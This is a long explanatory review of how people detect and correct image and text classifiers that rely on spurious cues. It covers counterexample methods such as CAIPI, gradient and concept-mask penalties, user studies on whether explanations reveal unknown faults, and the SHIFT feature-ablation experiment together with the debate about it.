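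2. The model predicts the label, and an explanation method called LIME scores the parts of the input. LIME makes many altered copies of the example with some parts missing, records the model's predictions for them, and fits a small linear model to the results. The parts with the largest weights in that linear model form the explanation.
3. A person checks both. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts that should not have counted.
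4. For each marked part, CAIPI makes c copies of the example with the same label. It fills the part with random content, gives it another value, or takes the part from a different example of the same class.
5. The developer adds the example and its copies to the training set and trains the model again.

Teso and Kersting call the copies counterexamples. Suppose a sick patient from the city hospital has a = 1, b = 2 and a target score of 4. The radiologist flags the marker, and CAIPI adds a copy with the marker in the county clinic's style, so that a = 1, b = −2 and the target is still 4. The image requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 4 and the copy requires w₁ − 2w₂ = 4, so only (4, 0) satisfies both. If every image has such a copy and training starts from zero, each pair's effects on w₂ cancel out, and the marker never gains any weight. But replacing the marker with one from another sick patient's image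 would change nothing, because all the sick patients in the dataset have the same marker.

The longer version of the paper, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), justifies the division of labour on the grounds that a person can't optimise a model's accuracy over a whole dataset and a machine can't resolve an ambiguity in it.

Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples on pictures of clothing that had the same kind of grey squares as Decoy MNIST. For each training image, they added one, three or five copies with the square's pixels randomised, and compared the results with those from the gradient penalty.

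| Correction | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8 | 48.2 |
| 1 counterexample per image | 93.8 | 82.1 |
| 3 counterexamples per image | 92.2 | 85.1 |
| 5 counterexamples per image | 92.4 | 85.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 89.8 | 85.3 |

The first counterexample brought most of the gain, and with five the method performed about as well as the penalty. Training accuracy fell under every correction, so a developer judging by it alone would have rejected them all.

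In this experiment, the program corrected every training image without human input, and it always knew where the square was. Human corrections are less reliable. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025), 713 people checked and corrected boxes around blurred faces, and the final boxes covered 76 to 78% of the correct area on average.

Two other experiments did run the full loop, again with simulated corrections. One used the coloured images from the earlier paper, where labels alone can't separate the two rules. Corrections had little effect on a linear classifier that keeps the sum of squared weights small, because it tends to spread its weight over both rules. A second classifier, which favours having only a few nonzero weights, clearly moved towards whichever rule the researchers chose when it was given corrections. The method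 therefore depends on a model that can express the intended rule without the other one. In the second experiment, which sorted newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, the corrected model's explanations were steadily closer to the words the researchers had classed as relevant.

Teso and Kersting also asked 17 students whether a model had learned the right rule. Without explanations, 35% said yes, compared with 65% when the explanations came to match the right rule and 12% when they did not.

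### Cost, faithfulness and faults without a location

The penalty takes little computation. On a laptop, Ross and colleagues needed 0.000045 seconds to compute the input gradient of a Decoy MNIST image and 1.54 seconds to produce a LIME explanation. For 60,000 training images, the gradients would take under three seconds and the LIME explanations more than a day. This difference matters because the penalty requires recomputing the gradients throughout training. CAIPI can use LIME because it explains only the examples it shows to a person. It needs more computation later, when five counterexamples per image make the training set six times as large.

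The penalty requires a model with usable gradients, which excludes models such as decision trees. Counterexamples work with any model that learns from labelled data. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) notes that sampling methods such as LIME are attractive because they are similarly flexible, but that their random samples can give an imprecise picture of what the model does.

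Both routes need an explanation that reveals the fault. Ross and colleagues built a dataset by joining measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumours, so that either set could predict the label. Their network was 92% accurate on average, and 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data, so it relied on the flowers. The input gradients showed this, but LIME picked out only one important feature, a tumour measurement. Someone using LIME's explanations would have had no reason to correct the model.

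After the person has made a correction, the two routes depend on the explanation to different degrees. The penalty acts on the gradient, which describes only small changes to the input. Suppose the X-ray model used the formula

score = 0.8a + 3.2·sign(b)

where sign(b) is +1 for the city's marker and −1 for the county's. At b = 2 a slight change in b has no effect, so the gradient is zero and so is the penalty. The marker nevertheless supplies 3.2 of the 4 points, and reversing it reverses the answer. A flexible network can learn a smooth version of this formula. A counterexample with the other marker would expose it at once, because the model would score the copy at −2.4 instead of 4. Counterexamples therefore test the dependence itself, provided that someone has found it and knows how to vary the cue.

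Neither method works well when a fault can't be traced to a specific part of the input. For example, a model may infer a patient's sex from the whole X-ray, which leaves a radiologist no particular region to circle. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that masks are hard to specify when individual inputs mean little to people, as with pixels or the numbers that represent a word in a language model. Counterexamples are somewhat more promising here, because a generative model can alter a whole image. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a system that generates altered versions of an image and lets a teacher accept or reject each one as training data. A human teacher sees the original and altered images side by side and doesn't need to mark anything. The experiments also include a teacher that decides at random, to separate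 the value of the judgements from the general benefit of extra training images. However, most of the experiments use an artificial teacher, which is a network trained on data without the spurious correlation. Developers would rarely have such data in practice.

### Corrections that fail to take hold

Slany mathematically analyzed how counterexamples affect random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Counterexamples made the model's decision rule more likely to change, but not always for the better. In a simulation, a filter could separate helpful counterexamples from unhelpful ones by checking whether the original example was typical of the dataset. The filter produced no counterexamples from outliers.

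A correction can also be right and still have too little influence. Slany calls this catastrophic feedback forgetting, where the person's corrections make up so small a share of the training data that the retrained model doesn't reflect them. In the two-cue model, suppose a radiologist corrects 10 of 1,000 images and CAIPI adds one counterexample for each corrected image. These counterexamples work slowly, like any rare exceptions in the training data. The part of the error that only they can correct takes about 220 steps to halve, while the rest halves in one step.

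To counteract the forgetting, Slany keeps the corrections outside the network as logical rules and combines the rules' conclusions with the model's predictions. In his experiments, this worked better than CAIPI. Giving the corrected examples more weight is simpler, and the result with 50 marked examples in every batch suggests that it can work.

Slany also extended CAIPI to tables, where random replacements easily produce impossible records. A language model writes the counterexamples, and logical rules check that they are valid. Another variant, FairCAIPI, corrects explanations to make a classifier treat groups more equally, and it outperformed the established method of reweighting training examples. For images, he replaced simple cut-and-paste edits with a generative network, which made the counterexamples more plausible and improved the model's decisions. He designed interfaces for people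 without machine-learning expertise but did not test them systematically. Like most results in this field, his therefore show what happens after a good correction, but not how often people would provide one.

### Masks drawn by other models

Recent large image models make hand-drawn masks even less practical. In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) use other models to create the masks. They worked mainly with vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches. For each class, a language model lists visible features, such as a long beak or wings for a bird. A segmentation model then looks for these features in the training images, and the regions it finds in an image together form that image's mask. The researchers drop features that appear in too few images of the class.

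During fine-tuning, an attribution method gives each patch a relevance score Φ between 0 and 1. The loss has three parts:

concept loss = −average of log Φ inside the mask

background loss = −average of log(1 − Φ) outside the mask

consistency loss = −log of the probability given to the class the model itself predicts

A background patch with a relevance of 0.5 counts as 0.69 in the average, and one with a relevance of 0.1 counts as 0.11, so training moves relevance out of the background. Unlike the 2017 penalty, this loss also falls as relevance in the right places rises.

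Elisha and colleagues fine-tuned four networks on 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 classes. They tested the networks on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard models tend to get wrong. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points for the classes in the fine-tuning images and 8.0 for the classes left out. On ObjectNet, which varies backgrounds and viewpoints, the gains were 6.1 and 6.5 points. The gains on the classes left out suggest that the networks learned to rely less on backgrounds in general. On sketches, which have little background to ignore, the gains were only 2.4 and 0.8 points.

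On images of rotated objects, one of the transformers scored 40.3% before fine-tuning, 44.8% with the loss of Ross and colleagues, 51.7% with an earlier method that used masks of whole objects, and 52.2% with concept masks, so the gain over the earlier method was small. Ross and colleagues designed their 2017 loss for training from scratch, and Elisha and colleagues had to adapt it to fine-tuning, so the 44.8% may understate how well it works. Concept masks had a clearer advantage in a separate test that used the same loss for both kinds of mask. In that test, the transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 16.1% to 24.1% with object masks and to 26.1% with concept masks. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, object masks lowered its accuracy from 81.5% to 80.3%, while concept masks raised it to 82.6%.

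Accuracy also depended on the attribution method. On ImageNet-A, it ranged from 25.9% with the weakest of four methods to 27.8% with the one the researchers chose. On artistic renditions, it ranged from 43.3% to 48.5%.

The relevance maps matched the outlines of objects better after fine-tuning, but this is weak evidence, since the loss trains the maps to do so. Elisha and colleagues report that without the consistency loss, the maps come to resemble the masks but accuracy is lower (18.0% instead of 24.1% on ImageNet-A). In *Going Beyond XAI*, a survey of such methods, Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024) observe that most studies measure explanation quality separately from prediction accuracy, and that the connection between the two is still unclear.

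Automatic masks also let a language model, rather than a person, decide what counts as a fault. Elisha and colleagues allow features beyond the object itself, such as water as evidence for a duck. That may help with most photographs of ducks, but a developer who wants the model to recognise a duck on a lawn would consider the water a spurious cue, and the mask would still let the model rely on it. The language model's list reflects common associations, which are often the source of shortcuts. The researchers recommend that experts write the list in specialised fields such as medical imaging, where the language model's version may be imprecise or incomplete.

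## Do explanations help people find a fault they were not told about?

A model can be trained on corrected explanations only after someone notices that an explanation is wrong. Experiments with people show how often this happens, but they test three tasks that are easy to confuse, and someone can succeed at one and fail at the others. The first is confirming a suspected fault. For example, a radiologist who has heard that an X-ray model may rely on the marker at the image edge can check whether it does. The second is finding an unknown fault, where the radiologist has to notice the model's reliance on the marker without being told about it. The third is giving a usable correction, where the radiologist already knows about the marker but has to point it out accurately enough for retraining to work.

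### Judging a model by its answers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a fictional company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw dogs of four breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and heat maps from a feature attribution method. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason.

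One model was sound. The others had learned from wrong labels, lost the trained weights of their top layer, been tested on breeds absent from their training data, or learned to rely on the background. Testers rejected the models that gave visibly wrong answers. The model trained on wrong labels, for example, got median ratings of 1, 2 and 1 with the three attribution methods. But testers nearly always gave the predictions as their reason, and seldom the heat maps.

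Across the three heat map methods, the model that relied on the background got median ratings of 2, 2 and 3, and the sound model got 4, 4 and 3. Most testers said the first model's heat maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended it. The maps probably had some effect, since two of the three methods produced a clear gap in ratings, but many testers were unsure what to conclude from them.

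In a separate test without participants, the researchers trained a network on birds against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest. All the attribution methods they tried gave weight to the background, so the maps themselves were not the problem. Adebayo and colleagues caution that the testers may have relied on the predictions because anyone can recognize a dog. People who can't check the model's answers might use the heat maps differently.

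### Planting a fault and keeping quiet about it

Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the case where the fault is unknown. They added an artefact to one class of training images, such as a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children before puberty. The other artefacts were a striped pattern and a blurred background. To check whether a model relied on the artefact, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many the model then reassigned to the artefact's class. They called a model spurious if it reassigned more than 85% of the images, and normal if it reassigned fewer than 10% for every artefact and class.

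They examined three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution produces heat maps. Concept activation measures how strongly a user-supplied concept affects the model's prediction of a class. Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced the model's prediction for a given input.

The researchers measured the visual similarity of heat maps on a scale where 1 means identical. They counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for two attribution methods on hand X-rays with the tag.

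| Measure | Heat maps compared | What a high value means | Input gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection (K-SSD) | Spurious model's map of a tagged image, and an ideal map that highlights only the tag | The method reveals a known fault | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern (CCM) | Both models' maps of an untagged image | The user has nothing to notice | 0.37 | 0.75 |
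| False alarm (FAM) | Both models' maps of a tagged image | The user may suspect a sound model | 0.51 | 0.68 |

Guided backpropagation highlighted a known tag better, but its maps of a sound model looked fairly similar to its maps of the spurious model, so it could easily raise a false alarm. The input gradient's CCM of 0.37 is harder to interpret. It is a weak similarity, so the two models' maps of untagged images did differ. But a map of an untagged image can't highlight the tag, and a user who has only the spurious model can't compare its maps with a sound model's.

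The two-cue X-ray model has the same problem. If an image has no marker, b is zero and the score is 0.8a. An explanation that lists each cue's contribution then attributes the whole score to the lungs, as it would for a sound model.

The other explanations also depended on knowing about the fault in advance. Concept activation revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but when they tested only medically relevant concepts, they found no significant difference between the spurious and normal models. Training-point ranking picked out more images with the artefact when a model relied on it, but the user had to know which input to examine and what to look for in the results. Heat maps and concept activation had difficulty detecting the background blur even when the researchers knew about it.

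They then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. They told one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
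| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and concept activation rejected the spurious model, so even a suspected fault was difficult to confirm, at least with heat maps. Among people who weren't warned, every kind of explanation lowered the model's median rating from 4 to 3, which suggests some doubt, but no group conclusively rejected it. To confirm a suspected fault, Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images that contain the suspected cue and computing the explanation for the class associated with it, which people can't do for a cue they haven't thought of.

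### Explainer Divergence Scores

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected to these measures. Heat maps, concept scores and training examples each need their own similarity function, so results can't be compared across kinds of explanation. The measures also have no fixed value for a useless explanation, which the researchers showed with artificial heat maps. Ideal maps scored 1.000 on K-SSD, 0.991 on CCM and 0.990 on FAM, while maps of pure noise scored 0.965, 0.996 and 0.996.

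Their alternative replaces the human user with a classifier.

1. Train 100 models on images with an artefact in one class and 100 models without that reliance, all from different starting weights.
2. Use 70 models from each group to produce explanations for a separate set of images, and label each explanation "spurious" or "non-spurious" according to the model it came from.
3. Train a classifier to predict this label from the explanation alone.
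4. Test it on new images with explanations from the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve.

The idea comes from information theory. For an ideal classifier,

loss ≈ 1 − D

where the loss is in bits and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups' explanations. D is 0 if the groups' explanations follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers were seldom good enough for this formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. On this scale, the ideal heat maps scored 0.823 and the noise 0.512. The ideal maps fell short of 1 because the researchers had made them identical for both kinds of model when an image came from an unaffected class and lacked the artefact.

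With real explanations of models that classify simple shapes, every method beat guessing.

| Explanation | Flat shapes: square | Flat shapes: stripe | Flat shapes: noise | 3D shapes: square | 3D shapes: stripe | 3D shapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 0.799 | 0.831 | 0.717 | 1.00 | 0.996 | 0.987 |
| Influential training examples | 0.887 | 0.881 | 0.795 | 0.675 | 0.867 | 0.703 |
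| Concept extraction | 0.715 | 0.707 | 0.744 | 0.595 | 0.720 | 0.569 |

The heat maps of 3D shapes were enough to identify spurious models almost perfectly, even for images from unaffected classes without the artefact. But Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would have alerted a person.

The two groups disagree because they define detection differently. Cardozo and colleagues count an explanation as successful if it contains information that separates spurious models from sound ones, whereas Adebayo and colleagues count it as successful if the person inspecting it would notice the fault. Both can be right, and Cardozo and colleagues accept that people often can't perceive the information their classifier uses.

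Their classifier also had an advantage over people because it learned from 140 models, half of which had the same artefact it later had to detect, so this was hardly a test of finding an unknown fault. It could also have relied on a shortcut, such as a general difference between the two groups' heat maps. A stricter test would train the classifier on models with one artefact and test it on models with another. Still, the high scores are a good reason to think that software could find faults that people miss.

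### Professionals at work

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with three professional fraud analysts. They reviewed real online purchases that a model had scored as neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent, and approved, rejected or escalated each one. The researchers varied what the analysts saw, with 500 purchases per condition. Each explanation listed six features of the purchase. Two conditions used sham explanations, one listing random features and the other irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. The main outcome was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

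| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost (%) | Seconds per decision | Decisions they felt sure of (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5 | 79.2 | 12 |
| Data and model score | 8.9 | 51.3 | 24 |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 | 27 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 65.6 | 33 |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 | 36 |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0 | 56.3 | – |
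| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7 | 62.2 | – |

The score made the analysts faster. Adding explanations slowed them down again and raised their confidence, but did not significantly change the revenue lost. The analysts rated the sham explanations as poor, but made about equally good decisions with them as with the real ones.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus et al., 2021), an earlier experiment with the same analysts, found that explanations improved accuracy compared with the score alone, although the analysts were most accurate with only the purchase data. In that experiment, half the purchases were fraudulent, compared with 15% in real reviews, and the analysts could not escalate. The benefit disappeared when Amarasinghe and colleagues made the conditions realistic. But there were only three analysts, and they all saw the explanations in the same order, so they may have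 learned to ignore them by the end.

These analysts were judging purchases rather than looking for faults in the model, but people often discover a fault in everyday use by disagreeing with an answer, and explanations did not help the analysts disagree more successfully. Other studies of decisions had similar results. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when heat maps were added, but the last gain was not statistically significant. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) describe a simplified version of assigning research papers to reviewers, in which people matched a short summary to one of several candidate articles. Explanations made them more confident but less accurate.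 A tool that highlighted the passages most similar to the summary, without explaining the model, did improve their choices.

### When true information hides the fault

Explanations can also make a bad model look better. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. Its accuracy is 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% it would get by predicting success for everyone.

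Eighty-three people each saw eight candidates with the model's predictions. One group got only the candidates' profiles and basic information about the model's origin. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of that plus charts of the candidates' grades and examples of similar candidates. The information was true but didn't reveal the rule. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the others, but nobody in any group worked out the full rule.

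Correll and colleagues show that a detailed display can make people less suspicious even when every item in it is correct, which is a risk for anyone searching for an unknown fault. Their study does not test good explanations, because they deliberately left out the feature attributions that would have exposed the model.

### Explanations of language models

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also found that explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy. Twenty-eight people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, with and without seeing its explanation of an earlier answer. With the explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

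*Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) studied a classifier for fake reviews. People who saw highlighted words often made up reasons for them that had nothing to do with the model. When a language model described broader patterns behind the words, participants began to reason about those patterns and compare them with their own judgement. Such descriptions may help people find faults that have no obvious location in the text, although the ones in the study were conjectures.

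In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked eighty participants to write instructions for a chatbot that offers emotional support. Before chatting with it, one group saw a diagram of how strongly the instructions activated concept directions inside the model for traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement). The diagram increased trust in the chatbot but did not change how often people revised their instructions.

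Across both groups, people's predictions differed from the readings for 11 of 15 traits. Karny and colleagues take this as evidence that people misjudge their chatbots, but they compared the predictions with the readings, not with what the chatbots went on to write. The readings were also weaker for some of the most important traits. In a check with instructions written to express a trait at five levels, the level explained 73 to 90% of the variation in the readings for traits such as empathy and toxicity, 56 to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 34% for hallucination.

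People do better when they can see that something has gone wrong. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026), 20 people tried to explain why a programming agent (a language model that carries out a task in many steps) had failed. They found the root cause 89% of the time with diagrams and plain-language explanations, and 42% of the time with the raw record of the agent's steps. In a similar study in *AgentStepper* (2026), 12 people worked with records of agents' runs, and two of the three tasks were to find the programming error that had made an agent fail. People in both studies knew from the failure that there was something to look for, whereas a faulty assumption can go unnoticed when a model's answers are right.

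Diagnosing a failure is also different from repairing it. In the user study for *DiLLS* (2026), a tool for examining multi-agent systems, participants proposed improvements but had no time to try them. A test of *XAgen* (2025), another such tool, had only eight participants, but they did make repairs, improving their systems' configurations step by step.

### Giving a usable correction

The best evidence on corrections comes from two experiments that Pesenti and colleagues presented at the AAAI 2026 conference. Earlier research had found that people who saw a system's correct outputs first came to rely on it too much, while those who saw its errors first underestimated it. Pesenti and colleagues investigated this effect because it could distort people's corrections in explanatory interactive learning, where the algorithm chooses the order of the examples.

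Participants had six seconds to confirm or move each box that an image classifier had supposedly placed around a blurred face. In the first experiment, 359 people checked 40 images, of which 60% had a correct box. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed the same for a third.

The order made little difference. The final boxes were about equally accurate in all three groups, and ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness were almost identical, at 3.06 to 3.13 out of 7. The one small effect was on difficult images where the model's box was misplaced. On these images, people who had seen more errors early on were slightly less inclined to follow the model. Their final boxes overlapped the model's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups.

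In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the developers had updated the model in between. The model's accuracy in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group, and the second session was the same for everyone. In the second session, the final boxes were about equally accurate in every group, and the model's earlier accuracy had no significant effect on agreement or trust.

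The difficulty of the image mattered far more than the order. In the first experiment, people's final boxes covered 88% of the correct area on easy images and 62% on difficult ones. People also made some correct explanations worse. When the model's box was correct but the image was difficult, their final box overlapped it by only 67% on average. Training on these corrections would therefore add some errors while removing others, so a developer might do better to ask several people about the difficult images.

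Participants knew from the instructions that the box belonged on the face, and anyone can recognise a face. A radiologist correcting an X-ray model has the harder task of deciding which regions are relevant to the disease. The face classifier was also fictitious, so nobody retrained it, and the experiments can't show whether corrections of this quality would improve a real classifier.

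## Can a person remove a wrong cue from inside a language model?

A person can use SAE features to see what a model represents and switch off the features it should not rely on, without marking anything in the input. Marks, Rager and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024; presented at ICLR 2025) with a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming).

### Biographies in which gender predicts the job

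The task is to tell from a short biography whether someone is a nurse or a professor. The training set contains only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicts the job perfectly, just as the marker predicts the disease in the two-cue X-ray model. A balanced test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

To build the classifier, Marks and colleagues ran each biography through Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights, averaged the activations of a late layer over all the tokens, and trained a linear classifier on the averages. On the balanced set it named the right profession 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. (Later accounts of the experiment put the first figure at 63% and 59%.)

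### Ranking the features

The researchers trained SAEs for the input layer and for several points in each later layer. An SAE rewrites the activations x at one point as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active that feature is, b is a constant, and ε is the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Here ε made up 1 to 15% of the variance.

To find the features that matter to the classifier, let m be the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. Then

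effect of feature i = m(with fᵢ set to 0) − m(unchanged)

If switching off a feature halves that probability from 0.9 to 0.45, m rises from 0.11 to 0.80 and the effect is 0.69.

There are too many features to switch off one at a time, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients. A single gradient can be misleading when the output has levelled off, as happened with the gradient penalty. Suppose a feature with an activation of 3 adds tanh(3) = 0.995 to a score, where tanh is a curve that climbs near zero and then flattens. Multiplying the gradient at 3 by the activation gives an estimate of only 0.03. Using the average gradient over ten points between 0 and 3 instead gives 1.14, much closer to the true effect. Marks and colleagues used this slower method because the simple one underestimated effects in the early layers.

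They added up each feature's effects over all the tokens in a biography, averaged these totals over biographies, and kept the 67 features whose average was above a threshold. SHIFT needs only this list of features, but the full method also measures how strongly features influence one another to build a graph called a sparse feature circuit.

### Judging, ablating and retraining

For each of the 67 features, the researchers examined the passages from a large text collection that activated it most and the words whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. They marked it as irrelevant. They kept another feature, which responded to "RN" and "nurse". In all, they judged 55 features irrelevant and kept the other 12.

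This step would hardly have been possible with neurons, the model's individual activations. In a separate survey, machine-learning researchers rated interpretability from 0 to 100, giving influential SAE features from this task an average of 81.5 and influential neurons an average of 36.0.

A SHIFT user has to know the task but doesn't have to suspect a particular fault, so Marks and colleagues say the method works even when the user doesn't know the unwanted signal in advance. But they did the judging themselves, on a dataset they had built around gender. The experiment doesn't show that someone who had not been warned would make the same choices, and people in the heat map studies often didn't.

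The researchers set the 55 features to zero and left everything else in place, including ε. This alone raised accuracy to 88.5%. They then retrained the linear classifier on the same biased biographies, with the features still set to zero.

Retraining helps because the remaining features had supplied only part of the score. In the two-cue model, retraining without the marker raises the weight on the lungs from 0.8 to 4.

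Retraining could also bring the fault back if the ablation left some of the marker's signal behind. If a tenth of the signal survives, b is now 0.2a, and retraining moves the weights from 0.8 and 1.6 to 3.57 and 2.15. The marker then supplies only 0.43 of the 4 points, and the answers stay right when it reverses, but the danger would be greater if more of the signal survived.

The table gives accuracies in per cent on the balanced set. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50 in the second column. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

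| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

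SHIFT with retraining did as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although it never used a biography of a male nurse or a female professor. The choice of features mattered, since ablating 55 random ones changed almost nothing. The features the researchers chose by judgement worked as well as those selected automatically using the balanced labels, and better for the worst group. The concept bottleneck, which uses only a biography's similarity to 20 job-related keywords such as "hospital" and "tenure", did fairly well without any SAE.

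The researchers later repeated the experiment with a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. Ablating 43 of its 46 influential features raised accuracy from 67.7% to only 76.0%, because the ablation also damaged the classifier's use of the profession. Retraining raised accuracy to 95.0%, again equal to the accuracy from training on balanced data.

### A cue made of a few words

Critics argued in 2025 that the biographies are too easy a test. English expresses gender largely through a few words, such as "she", "his" and "Mr", and many features in the circuit simply detect gendered pronouns or names.

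Ten of the 55 ablated features belong to the input layer, where the model looks up a list of numbers for each token before combining information from neighbouring tokens, so a feature there can respond only to the token itself. The critics ablated these ten and the other 45 separately. They also deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a new classifier on the edited text, without an SAE.

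| What the researchers removed | Profession (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 features | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| The 10 input-layer features | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| The other 45 features | 84 | 58.5 |
| Gendered words, classifier on layer 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |
| Gendered words, classifier on layer 4 | 86.5 | – |

The ten word-level features accounted for most of the improvement. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) had found a similar result in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, with 86% for the input layer alone, 84% for the later layers and 88% for both. They also reached 90% with a single SAE of a newer type at layer 4, so the cue can also be removed after the input layer.

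Deleting the words matched SHIFT with retraining only when the critics trained the classifier on layer 1. On layer 4, which the original experiment used, deletion gave 86.5% and SHIFT with retraining gave 93.1%. This favours SHIFT only slightly, because a developer can use layer 1 instead. For a different model, the critics trained a classifier directly on the input layer, so the language model did no processing. With gendered words deleted, this classifier reached 92.7%, compared with 89% for one trained on balanced data with the words left in.

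### Marks's reply

Marks agreed with the main criticism. In his reply, he distinguished between whether a method works as intended and whether it beats simpler methods. SHIFT worked as intended, though it could have failed if the ablations had left enough information for the classifier to relearn gender. The word-deletion result shows that SHIFT didn't beat simpler methods, and Marks thinks people often underrate the importance of that comparison.

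Marks considers it a shaky defense of SHIFT to say that word deletion will fail on harder problems while nothing suggests that SHIFT will. SHIFT may have worked on the biographies only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it would fail wherever deletion fails. He considers the results without input-layer features, which include the whole Gemma experiment, "very weak evidence" that SHIFT would work more generally. The critique lowered his confidence that SHIFT would succeed on a more complicated task, but he still thinks interpretability could solve a problem that almost no other technique can.

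He also says that SHIFT can expose a correlation nobody has noticed, whereas a developer has to know that gender is the problem to delete the gendered words. This is the more important claim for finding faulty assumptions, but the experiment didn't test it because everyone involved already knew about gender.

### Cues that cannot be deleted as words

A fairer test would use a cue that no list of words can capture, such as flattery, which can be expressed in many ways. It should also compare the method with simple alternatives. The person judging the features should not know what the cue is, so that the test shows whether people can find the cue as well as remove it.

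A test that uses features from later layers may still only detect particular words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes how a feature can seem to represent reasoning when it only detects a word like "wait", which is common in written-out reasoning. Steering the feature can make the model write "wait" more often, and the text may then look more reflective even though the label "reasoning" is wrong.

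Marks suggested a task from the work of Karvonen and colleagues, on which he was a co-author. It uses Amazon reviews, with product category and sentiment as the two signals. Reviewers can express disappointment in countless ways, so sentiment is harder to delete than gender. Karvonen and colleagues replaced the human judge with a language model and scored each SAE by

(accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

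By this measure, ablation in the original experiment scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. The SAEs also removed unwanted signals from the review classifiers, but the researchers did not compare this method with word deletion.

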